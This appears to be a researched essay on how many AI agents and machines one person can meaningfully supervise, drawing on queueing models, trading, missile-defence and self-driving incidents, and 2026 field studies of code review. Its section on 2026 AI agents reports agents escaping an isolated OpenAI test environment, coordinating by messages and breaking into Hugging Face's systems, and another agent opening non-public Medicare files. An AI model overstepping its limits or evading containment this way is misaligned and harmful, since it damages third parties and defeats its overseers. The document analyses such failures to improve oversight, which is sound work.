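If interaction time rises with the number of machines, a company that measures it with one or two agents and extrapolates will overestimate how many agents one person can supervise. In the speed test, the formula predicts that people could keep 5.4 of the slowest robots moving, using the interaction time of 2.53 from the fastest robots, but they managed 4.4.

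Olsen and Wood found that they overestimated neglect time when they measured it without a user. They had placed robots at random, given them random goals and timed how long they ran before getting stuck. Users saw dead ends coming and stepped in early. They also gave the robots short, safe goals because they didn't trust them with longer ones. The simulated robots never crashed or broke down, so people would probably trust real ones less.

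Waiting is another cause. The formula assumes that agents never need help at the same time. Suppose five agents each run for an average of 12 minutes before needing an average of 3 minutes of help, so their requests come at irregular times. By the standard queueing model for machines that share one repairer, the person makes about 16 visits an hour instead of 20, and each agent waits an average of nearly 4 minutes for each visit. The five agents therefore do about as much work as four whose requests never overlapped. A sixth would add fewer than 2 visits an hour, compared with the 4 it would need if it never had to wait.

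*Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) added such delays to predictions of how many drones one operator can control. Course slides about that work, *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's* (Corbin, Kunzi and Yue, 2009), list three of them. A drone waits while the operator understands and solves its problem, and it may also have to queue while the operator deals with other drones. It also waits when the operator has lost track of the situation and needs time to respond to a change. In a simulation of identical, independent drones, including the delays cut the predicted number by up to 67 percent, enough to reduce a prediction of five drones to fewer than two. The main cause was operators losing track of the situation.

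Cummings and Mitchell also examined a highly automated arrangement called management by exception, which should reduce the other two delays. Lost awareness alone still lowered the predicted number of machines one person can supervise by 36 percent, from five to about three. So a supervisor still has to keep track of agents that go ahead unless someone objects. These percentages come from a simulation and depend on the assumed time people need to notice a change.

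Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, trace part of the error to neglect time, which combines how long a robot can run alone with how long its operator believes it can. They measure the two separately. The robot's real ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the operator's estimate becomes less accurate. If an agent can run for 12 minutes but the manager checks it after 5, the original formula gives fewer than three agents instead of five. If she leaves it alone for 30 minutes, the agent sits idle or goes wrong for the last 18. *Fan-Out Revisited* reports that in the study that tested this model, the two most common older models both predicted too many robots.

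By this account, a more capable agent helps only if its supervisor learns how far to trust it. Learning this may be hard with AI agents, because each new model can change how long they perform well.

One way to raise the number of machines a person can supervise is to command them as a group. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025), a dissertation that reports three experiments, finds that group commands are necessary for large teams. But an operator who commands a group sees less of what each machine does and has less power to redirect any one of them. A manager can keep 40 agents busy with one instruction, but the number of busy agents doesn't show whether she would notice a mistake by one of them.

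In simulations of robots surveying an area, however, *Scheduling for Humans in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found that the largest manageable team was always at least as big as the fan-out estimate. Team size also depended on the order in which the person helped the robots. For example, if one agent needs 5 minutes of help and another needs 1, helping the first one first leaves them idle for 5 and 6 minutes, or 11 in total, while the reverse order leaves them idle for 6 and 1, or 7 in total. A tool that put the agents' shortest requests first could probably help a real supervisor, but not one who has lost track of what the agents are doing.

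A supervisor may also do better with fewer machines than the maximum. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo ran a simulation and an experiment in which several operators shared a set of robots. They concluded that operators may be more effective below full capacity. This agrees with the queueing table, where the last few requests an hour cause most of the delay.

### The responsibility vacuum

Queueing models keep the handling time fixed and let the backlog grow. At work, people under pressure may instead spend less time on each request to prevent a backlog. If 30 requests arrive an hour and each needs 3 minutes, the manager can keep up by spending 2 minutes on each. At 360 an hour, she could keep up only by spending 10 seconds on each, and would hardly be checking anything.

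In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) compare the rate at which software development agents produce decisions that need approval with the rate at which a person can meaningfully verify them. They argue that the person can understand each decision if agents produce decisions no faster than the person can verify them. If agents produce them much faster, approval continues as a formality, and reviewers rely on substitutes such as a report that the automated tests have passed. They define a responsibility vacuum as a case where an irreversible decision is made, but nobody had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it in the time available.

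When someone later asks who was responsible for a change, the reviewer may point to the tests. In some systems, the evidence that the tests passed is the agent's own report, which the software checks only for words such as "tests: pass". The program that coordinates the agents may check only that they have declared the task complete. Everyone can therefore follow the procedure without anyone understanding the change. The approval record looks the same whether the reviewer studied the code for an hour or not at all.

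Romanchuk and Bondar list the assumptions their argument needs. Agents can produce decisions faster than any fixed number of people can verify them. Each decision needs a recorded human approval. Nobody is responsible for batches of decisions or for the system as a whole, and the organisation values speed over careful checking. The argument depends heavily on the last assumption. Without it, agents would have to wait for people to check their decisions, and the company would have a backlog instead of a responsibility vacuum.

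Romanchuk and Bondar did not measure anything. Their code examples are illustrations, and they say that their argument doesn't depend on knowing where the threshold lies. They do claim that verification abruptly stops working altogether once the threshold is crossed. The experiments on speed and accuracy that Heitz reviews point to a more gradual decline, since people with less time made more errors but still did better than chance over a wide range. A reviewer with too many approvals could also study one in six properly and sign the rest, and she would then be responsible in the full sense for those she studied.

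Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that adding automated checks makes the problem worse, because reviewers with limited time rely on whatever evidence is quickest to check and look less at the code. This is plausible, and an experiment could test it. But their definition of meaningful verification excludes approving a change because its tests passed, so better tests can never count as an improvement in human capacity, however many faults they catch. A company that mainly wants fewer faults could reasonably accept such a vacuum if the tests were good enough.

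Romanchuk and Bondar propose three remedies, each of which removes one of the assumptions. A company can slow the agents to the speed of its reviewers and give up much of the gain from automation. It can make someone responsible for a whole batch, which is roughly what Sumner did when he took responsibility for a million new lines of code that he had not read in full. The person responsible accepts that some individual decisions will be wrong, and needs a way to estimate how many. Or the company can let the software decide and accept liability as an organisation. Romanchuk and Bondar concede that this last remedy formalises the vacuum instead of removing it, and that the necessary law is largely undeveloped.

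## What incident reports show about loops too fast for people

Models of supervision predict that people will miss deadlines when machines outpace them. Regulators and accident investigators have recorded what happened when machines did outpace people, sometimes timing events to the tenth of a second. The most precise records cover securities trading, air defence and self-driving cars, and detailed records of AI agents have existed since 2026.

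### Trading

On 6 May 2010 US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, in what is now called the flash crash. Much of the selling came from one trader who wanted to sell 75,000 E-Minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader could have handled the sale personally but used a program that sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Such a program would sell 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 changed hands, and 4,500 if panic pushed the volume to 50,000, so it sold faster as the market became more frantic. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that it sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m.

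At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME, the exchange where E-Minis trade, paused trading in them for five seconds. According to the Institute for Financial Markets (2011), traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none, and the pause began just as the contract hit its low for the day. Prices then recovered. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with letting buyers come forward. The company was praising its own safeguard, but slides from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010) also date the start of the rebound to the pause. The timing doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery, but the end of the selling program cannot have caused it, because the program ran until 2:51.

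During the five-second pause, a trader already watching the screen could cancel an order but could read only about 20 words, so nobody could have used the pause to work out why prices were falling. Other trading programs could do much more in that time. The people who mattered most in this loop were probably those who had chosen the pause's trigger and length beforehand.

In June 2010 the SEC approved a longer automatic halt, called a circuit breaker, for individual shares. If a share's price moved 10 percent within five minutes, all US exchanges had to stop trading it for the next five, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Five minutes is long enough to read the news and phone a colleague. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that members of a committee advising the regulators thought CME's five-second halt had worked well but might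 be too short if major news moved the market.

On 1 August 2012, the software that Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker, used to send its customers' orders to the market was running discontinued code. While processing 212 small orders, it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over 45 minutes, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*. That is about 1,500 trades a second. Knight lost more than $460 million and came close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

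Nobody could have approved 1,500 trades a second one by one, but 45 minutes was long enough to shut the software down. The orders kept flowing while Knight's technology staff looked for the fault, according to Quimbee's case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. A kill switch, which stops a whole system at once, lets people stop the problem before they understand it. The losses averaged about $10 million a minute, so if they built up evenly, stopping the software after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million.

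Automatic emails had also pointed to an error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The SEC faulted the firm for lacking automatic controls. One that compared the orders leaving the software with the orders customers had placed could have detected millions of unrequested orders without anyone knowing their cause. Another would have blocked orders once the firm exceeded a preset capital limit. The rule requiring such safeguards was already in force, and the Knight case was the SEC's first enforcement action under it, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*.

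### Air and missile defence

Patriot is a US missile system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. It can engage targets by itself (automatic mode) or leave the decision to fire to an operator (semi-automatic mode). In 2017 remarks for the think tank CNAS, an army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s describes it as one of the first American weapons to apply lethal force with little direct human oversight.

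During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries apparently shot down nine Iraqi missiles. They also shot down an American and a British fighter, killing three crew, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. A battery mistakenly tracked another US fighter, which bombed a radar in response. The Army Research Laboratory puts friendly fire at 18 percent of Patriot's engagements, which matches the two fighters out of eleven shootdowns.

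One type of Iraqi missile took six to seven minutes to reach its target and another took three to four, according to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004). Crews had less time than that because the radar first had to detect the missile, but they probably still had enough for a yes-or-no decision if they had good evidence.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the systems for telling friend from foe performed poorly and that crews could not combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors, SpaceNews reports. The board called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*. The AI Incident Database, which reprints The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), records that someone approved the shot that killed the American pilot, so at least one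 of the two shootdowns happened with a person in the loop.

A careful operator might well approve such a shot. The course slides estimate that failing to fire at a real missile could kill thousands of people, while firing at a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If the death tolls are 1,000 and 10, firing saves lives on average whenever the chance that the target is a missile exceeds about 1 percent. An operator who reasons this way will approve nearly everything the display labels as a missile, including friendly aircraft labeled by mistake.

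The Defense Science Board nevertheless concluded that the systems had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a larger part in choosing targets. An army briefing after the incidents also recommended running Patriot manually. Both recommendations depend on operators having better information than the faulty label. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the briefing also urged better communications and safe areas for friendly aircraft, designated in advance. These measures address the need for better information more directly. Planners can take hours to designate a safe area that crews can then apply in seconds.

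### Driving

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, whose job was to take over if the software failed, had been in charge of the car for about 19 minutes, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

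The car was travelling at 43 miles per hour when it detected Herzberg about six seconds before the crash. The software could not determine whether she was a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle. It identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid her, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

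Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to reduce erratic behaviour, and relied on the operator to intervene. Streetsblog USA's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) explains that Uber had not designed the system to alert her. Transport Topics reports that the operator looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The car hit Elaine Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

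At 43 miles per hour a car covers 63 feet a second. With hard braking, at about 70 percent of the force of gravity, it needs roughly 88 feet to stop. The car was about 76 feet away, little more than a second's travel, when the software recognised the danger, so even instant braking by the software or a driver could not have stopped it in time, though the impact would have been much slower. A driver who started to react six seconds before the crash would have had 378 feet and needed about 183, allowing 1.5 seconds to react. That was enough for an attentive driver who saw Herzberg as early as the sensors did, although at night a person might have seen her later.

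To take over from a semi-autonomous car, drivers have to look up, work out what is happening, judge whether the car is already dealing with it, and then act. How long this takes depends on what they were doing before, and some never act. In an experiment at Volvo Cars, almost 30 percent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. The article gives this as an example of people trusting machines too much. If that is right, those drivers were waiting for the car to act, and a few more seconds would not necessarily have helped.

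The Tempe operator looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. A system that tracked her eyes could have warned her, or stopped the car, well before Herzberg came into view. Such monitoring gains time because inattention usually develops over minutes, whereas the hazard may appear only seconds before a crash. The NTSB recommended that Arizona and other states require companies, before they test self-driving cars, to explain how they will manage inattentive operators, The Nation Thailand reports.

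### AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet. The agents got out and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to a test and advise that they needn't stop it |
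| 5 July | A second alert leads staff to take an internal service offline and add restrictions |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A third alert at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and starts containment |

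Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, without knowing who was responsible, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. OpenAI made the link a week after the attack ended and nine days after it began.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports an investigation on OpenAI's premises by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. According to the summary in UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the period studied, and about 700 of them later joined the attack. The investigation focused mainly on 7 to 13 July. If all the traffic fell in those seven days, a new message or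 file appeared about every nine seconds. At one minute per item, seven people reading around the clock could have kept up.

So a large company could have handled the volume, and people also had 14 days between the alert on 27 June and the intrusion. The staff who investigated that alert already knew that agents were leaving messages for one another, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not see how significant this was. It concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The agents' speed made the traffic harder to follow, but a person who had judged the first alert differently could have stopped the test before it harmed Hugging Face.

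In the Australian case, OpenAI took even longer to notice. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what happened next, based on emails and text messages released to parliament.

| Stage | Time taken |
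|---|---|
| From the agent's access to OpenAI's record of it, by 12 August | about 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the government on 10 September | 29 days |
| From the email to its first reading by a government team | almost 36 hours |
| From the first reading to taking the portal offline on 15 September | about 4 days |

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems had not detected the access. The harm seems to have been small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and that ministers called the impact minor.

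OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of past agent runs. A person spending one second on each run would need about 32 years to look through a billion, so software had to do most of the searching. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company now monitors tests in real time and that an alarm sounds if a model uses the internet in an unexpected way. He said this allowed OpenAI to report another improper access to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026).

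In November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said Australia would require AI companies to report such incidents and would set up an AI safety regulator, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The underlying recommendation asks the government only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports. Requiring notice within 48 hours of discovery would have cut about 27 days from the 88 between the access and the portal's closure, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed.

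### What people can do in the time available

The incidents suggest roughly how much noticing, understanding and acting people can fit into the time before harm.

| Time before harm | What people can still do | What they cannot do | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than about a second | Set rules beforehand | Approve or stop a single action while it runs | Each of Knight's trades |
| A few seconds | Take a simple step they are ready for | Look up, understand the situation and then choose | Tempe, the five-second pause |
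| Minutes | Stop a whole system, or decide on the evidence displayed | Find the cause or gather missing evidence | Knight's total losses, Patriot |
| Days | Read, consult others and shut the system down | Respond to something nobody has noticed or recognised | Hugging Face |

The boundaries are approximate, and the same event can fall into two rows. Each of Knight's trades was too fast to stop, but the losses accumulated over 45 minutes. If they built up evenly, stopping the software after 20 minutes would have prevented more than half of the loss. The Tempe crash was a single event, so intervening after it could not have reduced the harm. The Medicare agent broke in between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian time, so an alarm might have given someone minutes to respond. Without an alarm, OpenAI took 54 days to notice, so it made no difference how quickly the harm occurred.

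Incident reports can show that a kind of loop has failed, and how, but not how often it fails. Regulators investigated these cases because something went badly wrong, and few people write a report when a trader notices a faulty program and switches it off in the first minute. Patriot is the only case here with a failure rate, two in eleven engagements, and even that excludes every friendly aircraft that crews correctly left alone. Infobae reports that after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic checked hundreds of millions of conversation logs and found no similar cases involving Australian sites, although this was the company's review of its own models.

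Investigators also know how an incident ended, which makes Knight's unread emails look like an obvious warning, but staff who receive many automatic messages may have had little reason to single these out. First accounts also change. According to the preliminary report on Tempe, the software recognized 1.3 seconds before impact that it needed to brake. Hugging Face later corrected its account of how long the attack had lasted, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

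### Automating, slowing, limiting and authorizing in advance

Automatic checks are the only option when harm takes less than a second and the machine cannot wait. They work best where software can detect the fault without understanding it, as with Knight's unrequested orders. They do worse when the judgement is hard. Patriot's faulty identification came from an automatic check, and Uber turned off its emergency braking because it might cause erratic behaviour. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI ran its automatic reviewer on records of the agents' activity and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. But the company chose those records knowing what was in them, so the test doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would raise in ordinary work.

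Slowing the process gives people time, provided that everyone involved can wait. An exchange can pause trading for everyone at once, so no trader loses out to a faster rival. A test car can drive more slowly, but an air defence crew cannot slow an incoming missile. A company that slows its own AI agents bears the whole disadvantage of the delay while its competitors carry on.

The capital limit that Knight lacked would have worked no matter how fast the machine acted, like the hourly cap on an agent's payments. A limit fails if the machine can get around it, as OpenAI's agents did when they found a way out of the isolated test environment. After the incident, OpenAI initially blocked all outgoing network access from that environment.

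Authorizing actions in advance lets people decide while they still have hours to think. Patriot's safe areas are a good use of this approach, but the flash-crash program was a poor one. The trader authorized the sale of 75,000 contracts without a minimum price, so the program kept selling as the market fell. A minimum price would have stopped the program even with no one watching.

A kill switch is still useful when all of these fail, but only if it works quickly. OpenAI began shutting down the evaluation on 20 July. It stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had not identified earlier.

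## Field studies of people who supervise AI agents

Incident reports cover failures, but researchers have also followed people who work with AI agents on ordinary days. Most of them are programmers, because the software that stores their code records who wrote, reviewed and accepted each change.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a mid-sized software company that cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before someone merges it into the product. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month within a year.

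Developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI probably caused only part of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusting for company-wide changes in each month, and their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

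### Where the extra reviewing went

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed per developer per month | 5,246 | 12,505 |
| Lines in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
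| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that AI software reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. A silent approval doesn't prove that the reviewer skimmed the change, since a careful reader may find nothing to say. But if reviewers had read everything as closely as before, they would probably have commented on more pull requests.

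A rough calculation suggests that reading speed alone doesn't explain the drop. At 20 to 40 lines a minute, which is only one programmer's estimate, a developer could read a colleague's 12,505 lines of changes in 5 to 10 hours, or about one working day a month. Careful checking takes longer. If it takes 3.5 times as long as reading, as studying did in the experiment by Dirix and colleagues, checking one colleague's code would take 18 to 36 hours a month, or roughly two to five working days. The company could have paid for that time, but it relied more on software, and late in the study it began to approve some changes automatically.

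After the target, changes the company had labelled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to the final decision than the same author's other changes of similar size in the same month. The records show only how much time passed, not how long anyone spent on a change, so a change that waited 30 hours may have had five minutes of someone's attention.

The elapsed times show a queue. At the worst point in 2025, one change in ten took more than about 66 hours from the first saved work to the merge. Delays then shortened, but mainly because more changes skipped human review. Among changes that a person commented on, the slowest tenth took more than 73 hours in 2026, up from about 63 before the surge.

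### What flat merge and revert rates can show

The share of pull requests that the company merged fell gradually from 91 to 85 percent, and the share that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse. They claim no more than that, because both rates can stay flat while reviewing gets worse.

The merge rate depends on how good the changes are and how strict the reviewers are. If 10 percent of changes deserve rejection and reviewers catch all of them, they merge 90 percent, and every merged change is sound. If 20 percent deserve rejection and reviewers catch only half of them, they still merge 90 percent, but one in nine merged changes is faulty.

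A revert is better evidence because it happens after the merge, when someone finds a fault and undoes the change. But reverts miss faults that people repair with new changes, as well as security holes that nobody has found. He and colleagues therefore looked for follow-up fixes. Authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the week after an AI-written change than after another change. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general, not only with fixes. The check is coarse because the data don't show whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change.

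A flat revert rate also means more reverts in total when volume grows, and customers who run into faults care about the total rather than the rate. He and colleagues estimate that each developer's reverts rose by a factor of 1.4 while all pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8.

Still, if human reviewers had been catching many serious faults that show up quickly, and nothing had replaced those reviewers, reverts should have become more common. Perhaps the reviewers had caught few such faults, AI reviewers now catch them, or developers gave AI the safer changes. Each explanation would suggest a different lesson for managers. The company could find out which is right by sending a random sample of changes to careful human review and, six months later, comparing their faults with those in the other changes.

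### Public code projects

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, about the same as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for much of it. Among contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. By the end of the period, the method detected AI in 17 percent of pull requests. That figure is a minimum, so some of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use probably contained AI-written code too.

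*On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people made with AI closed without an explicit review. These pull requests also closed faster than others, in under a day on average for some groups of contributors, whereas He and colleagues found that AI-written changes took longer. Both findings can be true, because a change that nobody reviews doesn't have to wait for a reviewer. The studies also made different comparisons, since He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month. About two-thirds of the AI-assisted pull requests in *On Autopilot?* came from people who did not own the code they were changing, and these contributors got less scrutiny than core members did.

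### Agents that wait for people

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on a whole workforce that uses agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, the agents that employees directed interactively logged six hours for every hour an employee worked. They call human attention the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. At 238 words a minute, 20 hours of reading covers about 286,000 words. At 3,200 words per request, the average that Long and colleagues cite, an employee's agents would write that much in a week if the employee made about 18 requests a day.

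Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in the Fortune article *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that agents spent 80 percent of elapsed session time waiting for a person. The title quotes an employee's description of the job. This waiting, like the waiting in Zhu and colleagues' logs, doesn't show that people were overloaded, because an agent also waits while its user is at lunch. If the six hours of agent time per employee hour include waiting, the agents worked for only about 1.2 of those hours.

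Hochstein (2026), a software engineer who writes about system failures, points out in the blog post *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that Anthropic's paper never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent probably costs little. The delay matters if someone is waiting for the result, and the share of time agents spend waiting doesn't measure how often that happens.

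Employees also spent more of their sessions on what the company calls "meta-work", which includes setting up, directing and monitoring agents. The share rose from 10 percent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. The direction is plausible, but a share of sessions is a weak measure of how much time supervision takes, because a session may last only two minutes and a person can spend an hour reading an agent's report without opening one. Wilmers and colleagues also mention employees building tools to make their agents' work visible, so part of the increase may be work that saves time later.

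The company studied its own staff and product while preparing to go public. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that the study drew on internal records, surveys and 17 interviews, and compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who did not. As at He and colleagues' company, the engineers were not a random sample of programmers, and few employers give their staff as much access to AI or as much reason to use it.

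Most agents work only briefly before they need a person. Claude Code's median stretch of work was about 45 seconds and had stayed fairly stable, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the longest stretches, roughly one in a thousand, nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45.

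These stretches are close to what Olsen and Goodrich call neglect time, although an agent can stop because it has finished or keep running after it has gone wrong. If a developer needs one minute to read a result and type the next request, an agent that runs for 45 seconds gives a fan-out of 1.75. That fits the finding in Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* that 84 percent of users run one or two agents at a time, though the data come from a company that sells analytics to software teams. With a 45-minute run, fan-out is 46 if checking the result still takes one minute, but only 4 if it takes 15. Longer runs therefore let one person supervise many more agents only if checking time doesn't grow with the work.

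### Researchers with a deadline and without one

*We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026) describes an exercise at Microsoft in which 12 researchers in three teams had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper using several AI tools. A silent observer sat with each team and recorded what it did with the AI's outputs. In the 33 recorded interactions, the teams accepted one output unchanged and modified five. The observers recorded no decision for the other 27.

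Sankaran and Banerjee call the gap between producing outputs and evaluating them, meaning reading closely enough to catch a substantively wrong claim, a "consumption bottleneck". All three teams they studied complained of having too much to take in, and two admitted pressing on instead of checking. One team decided about half an hour in not to use AI to design its experiment. Part of the problem was a channel limit, since people lost time copying text between tools.

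Some of the 27 blanks may be outputs that someone checked, because observers could record only decisions that the team made visibly, and they may have been overloaded too. The count of interactions also looks low, because 33 over three 100-minute sessions is one every nine minutes per team, while people who work alone with a chatbot usually send messages far more often. Much of the AI use was probably private, so the records are better evidence that teams made few joint decisions about AI output than that individuals ignored it. The organisers imposed the deadline, and there was no comparison group without AI.

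An automated system given the same problem wrote a complete draft in the time that remained, without human help. Nobody scored the quality of that draft or of the teams' papers, so the result shows only that software can produce a draft faster than a team can evaluate one.

*The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, reports fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, done for the research institute Data & Society. The scientists they observed give agents ordinary laboratory tasks, such as computing a statistic or drawing a plot, to find out whether the agents do the work in a way that scientists would accept. They run the agents under fixed conditions and examine the results, logs and failures afterwards rather than watching continuously, so they don't have to keep up with the agents.

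Even with this arrangement, some errors were hard to see. Closer review of a task that looked complete would sometimes reveal a shortcut, misaligned data or a flawed reference. In other cases the wording of the prompt had changed what the team was testing. Passi and Singh argue that a pause button is useless to people who can't tell what the agent has done or when to stop it. They also suggest that more reliable agents can be harder to supervise, because people relax when things usually go well.

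Passi and Singh studied a team whose job is to test agents. Its members choose the tasks and have reason to suspect the results, so most users probably find fewer problems than they do. The fieldwork didn't measure how long reviews took, but it showed that reviewing agents' work is difficult even without a deadline.

### Seconds per decision

Journalists have reported how many seconds people spend on each decision, which the code records don't include. Their two best-known cases don't involve AI agents, but in both, people had to approve large numbers of suggestions from a computer.

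ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reports that over two months in 2022, doctors at the US health insurer rejected more than 300,000 payment requests that software had flagged. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, enough time to read about five words, and about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting 50 rejections took 10 seconds, so the average seems to come from doctors signing rejections in batches. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings.

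+972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024) reports that the Israeli military used software to choose people to bomb in Gaza, based on interviews with unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person the software had marked, mainly to make sure the target was a man. He could have read about 80 words in that time. The military denied that it uses AI to identify militants. It described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently.

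The Cigna figure of 1.2 seconds is an average from internal records, while the Gaza figure of 20 seconds is one person's recollection, which the military disputes. Neither figure includes work others did before the case reached the approver. If nobody had examined the evidence by then, the approver had too little time to do so, whatever the decision was.

### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

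Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents not only gives people too much to check but also weakens the abilities that supervisors need. The argument extends Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point about automation, that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine needs help. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who can't follow everything take shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, may assume that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct if it passes its tests. The researchers also warn that careless approvals could shape later models, because companies train models on human feedback.

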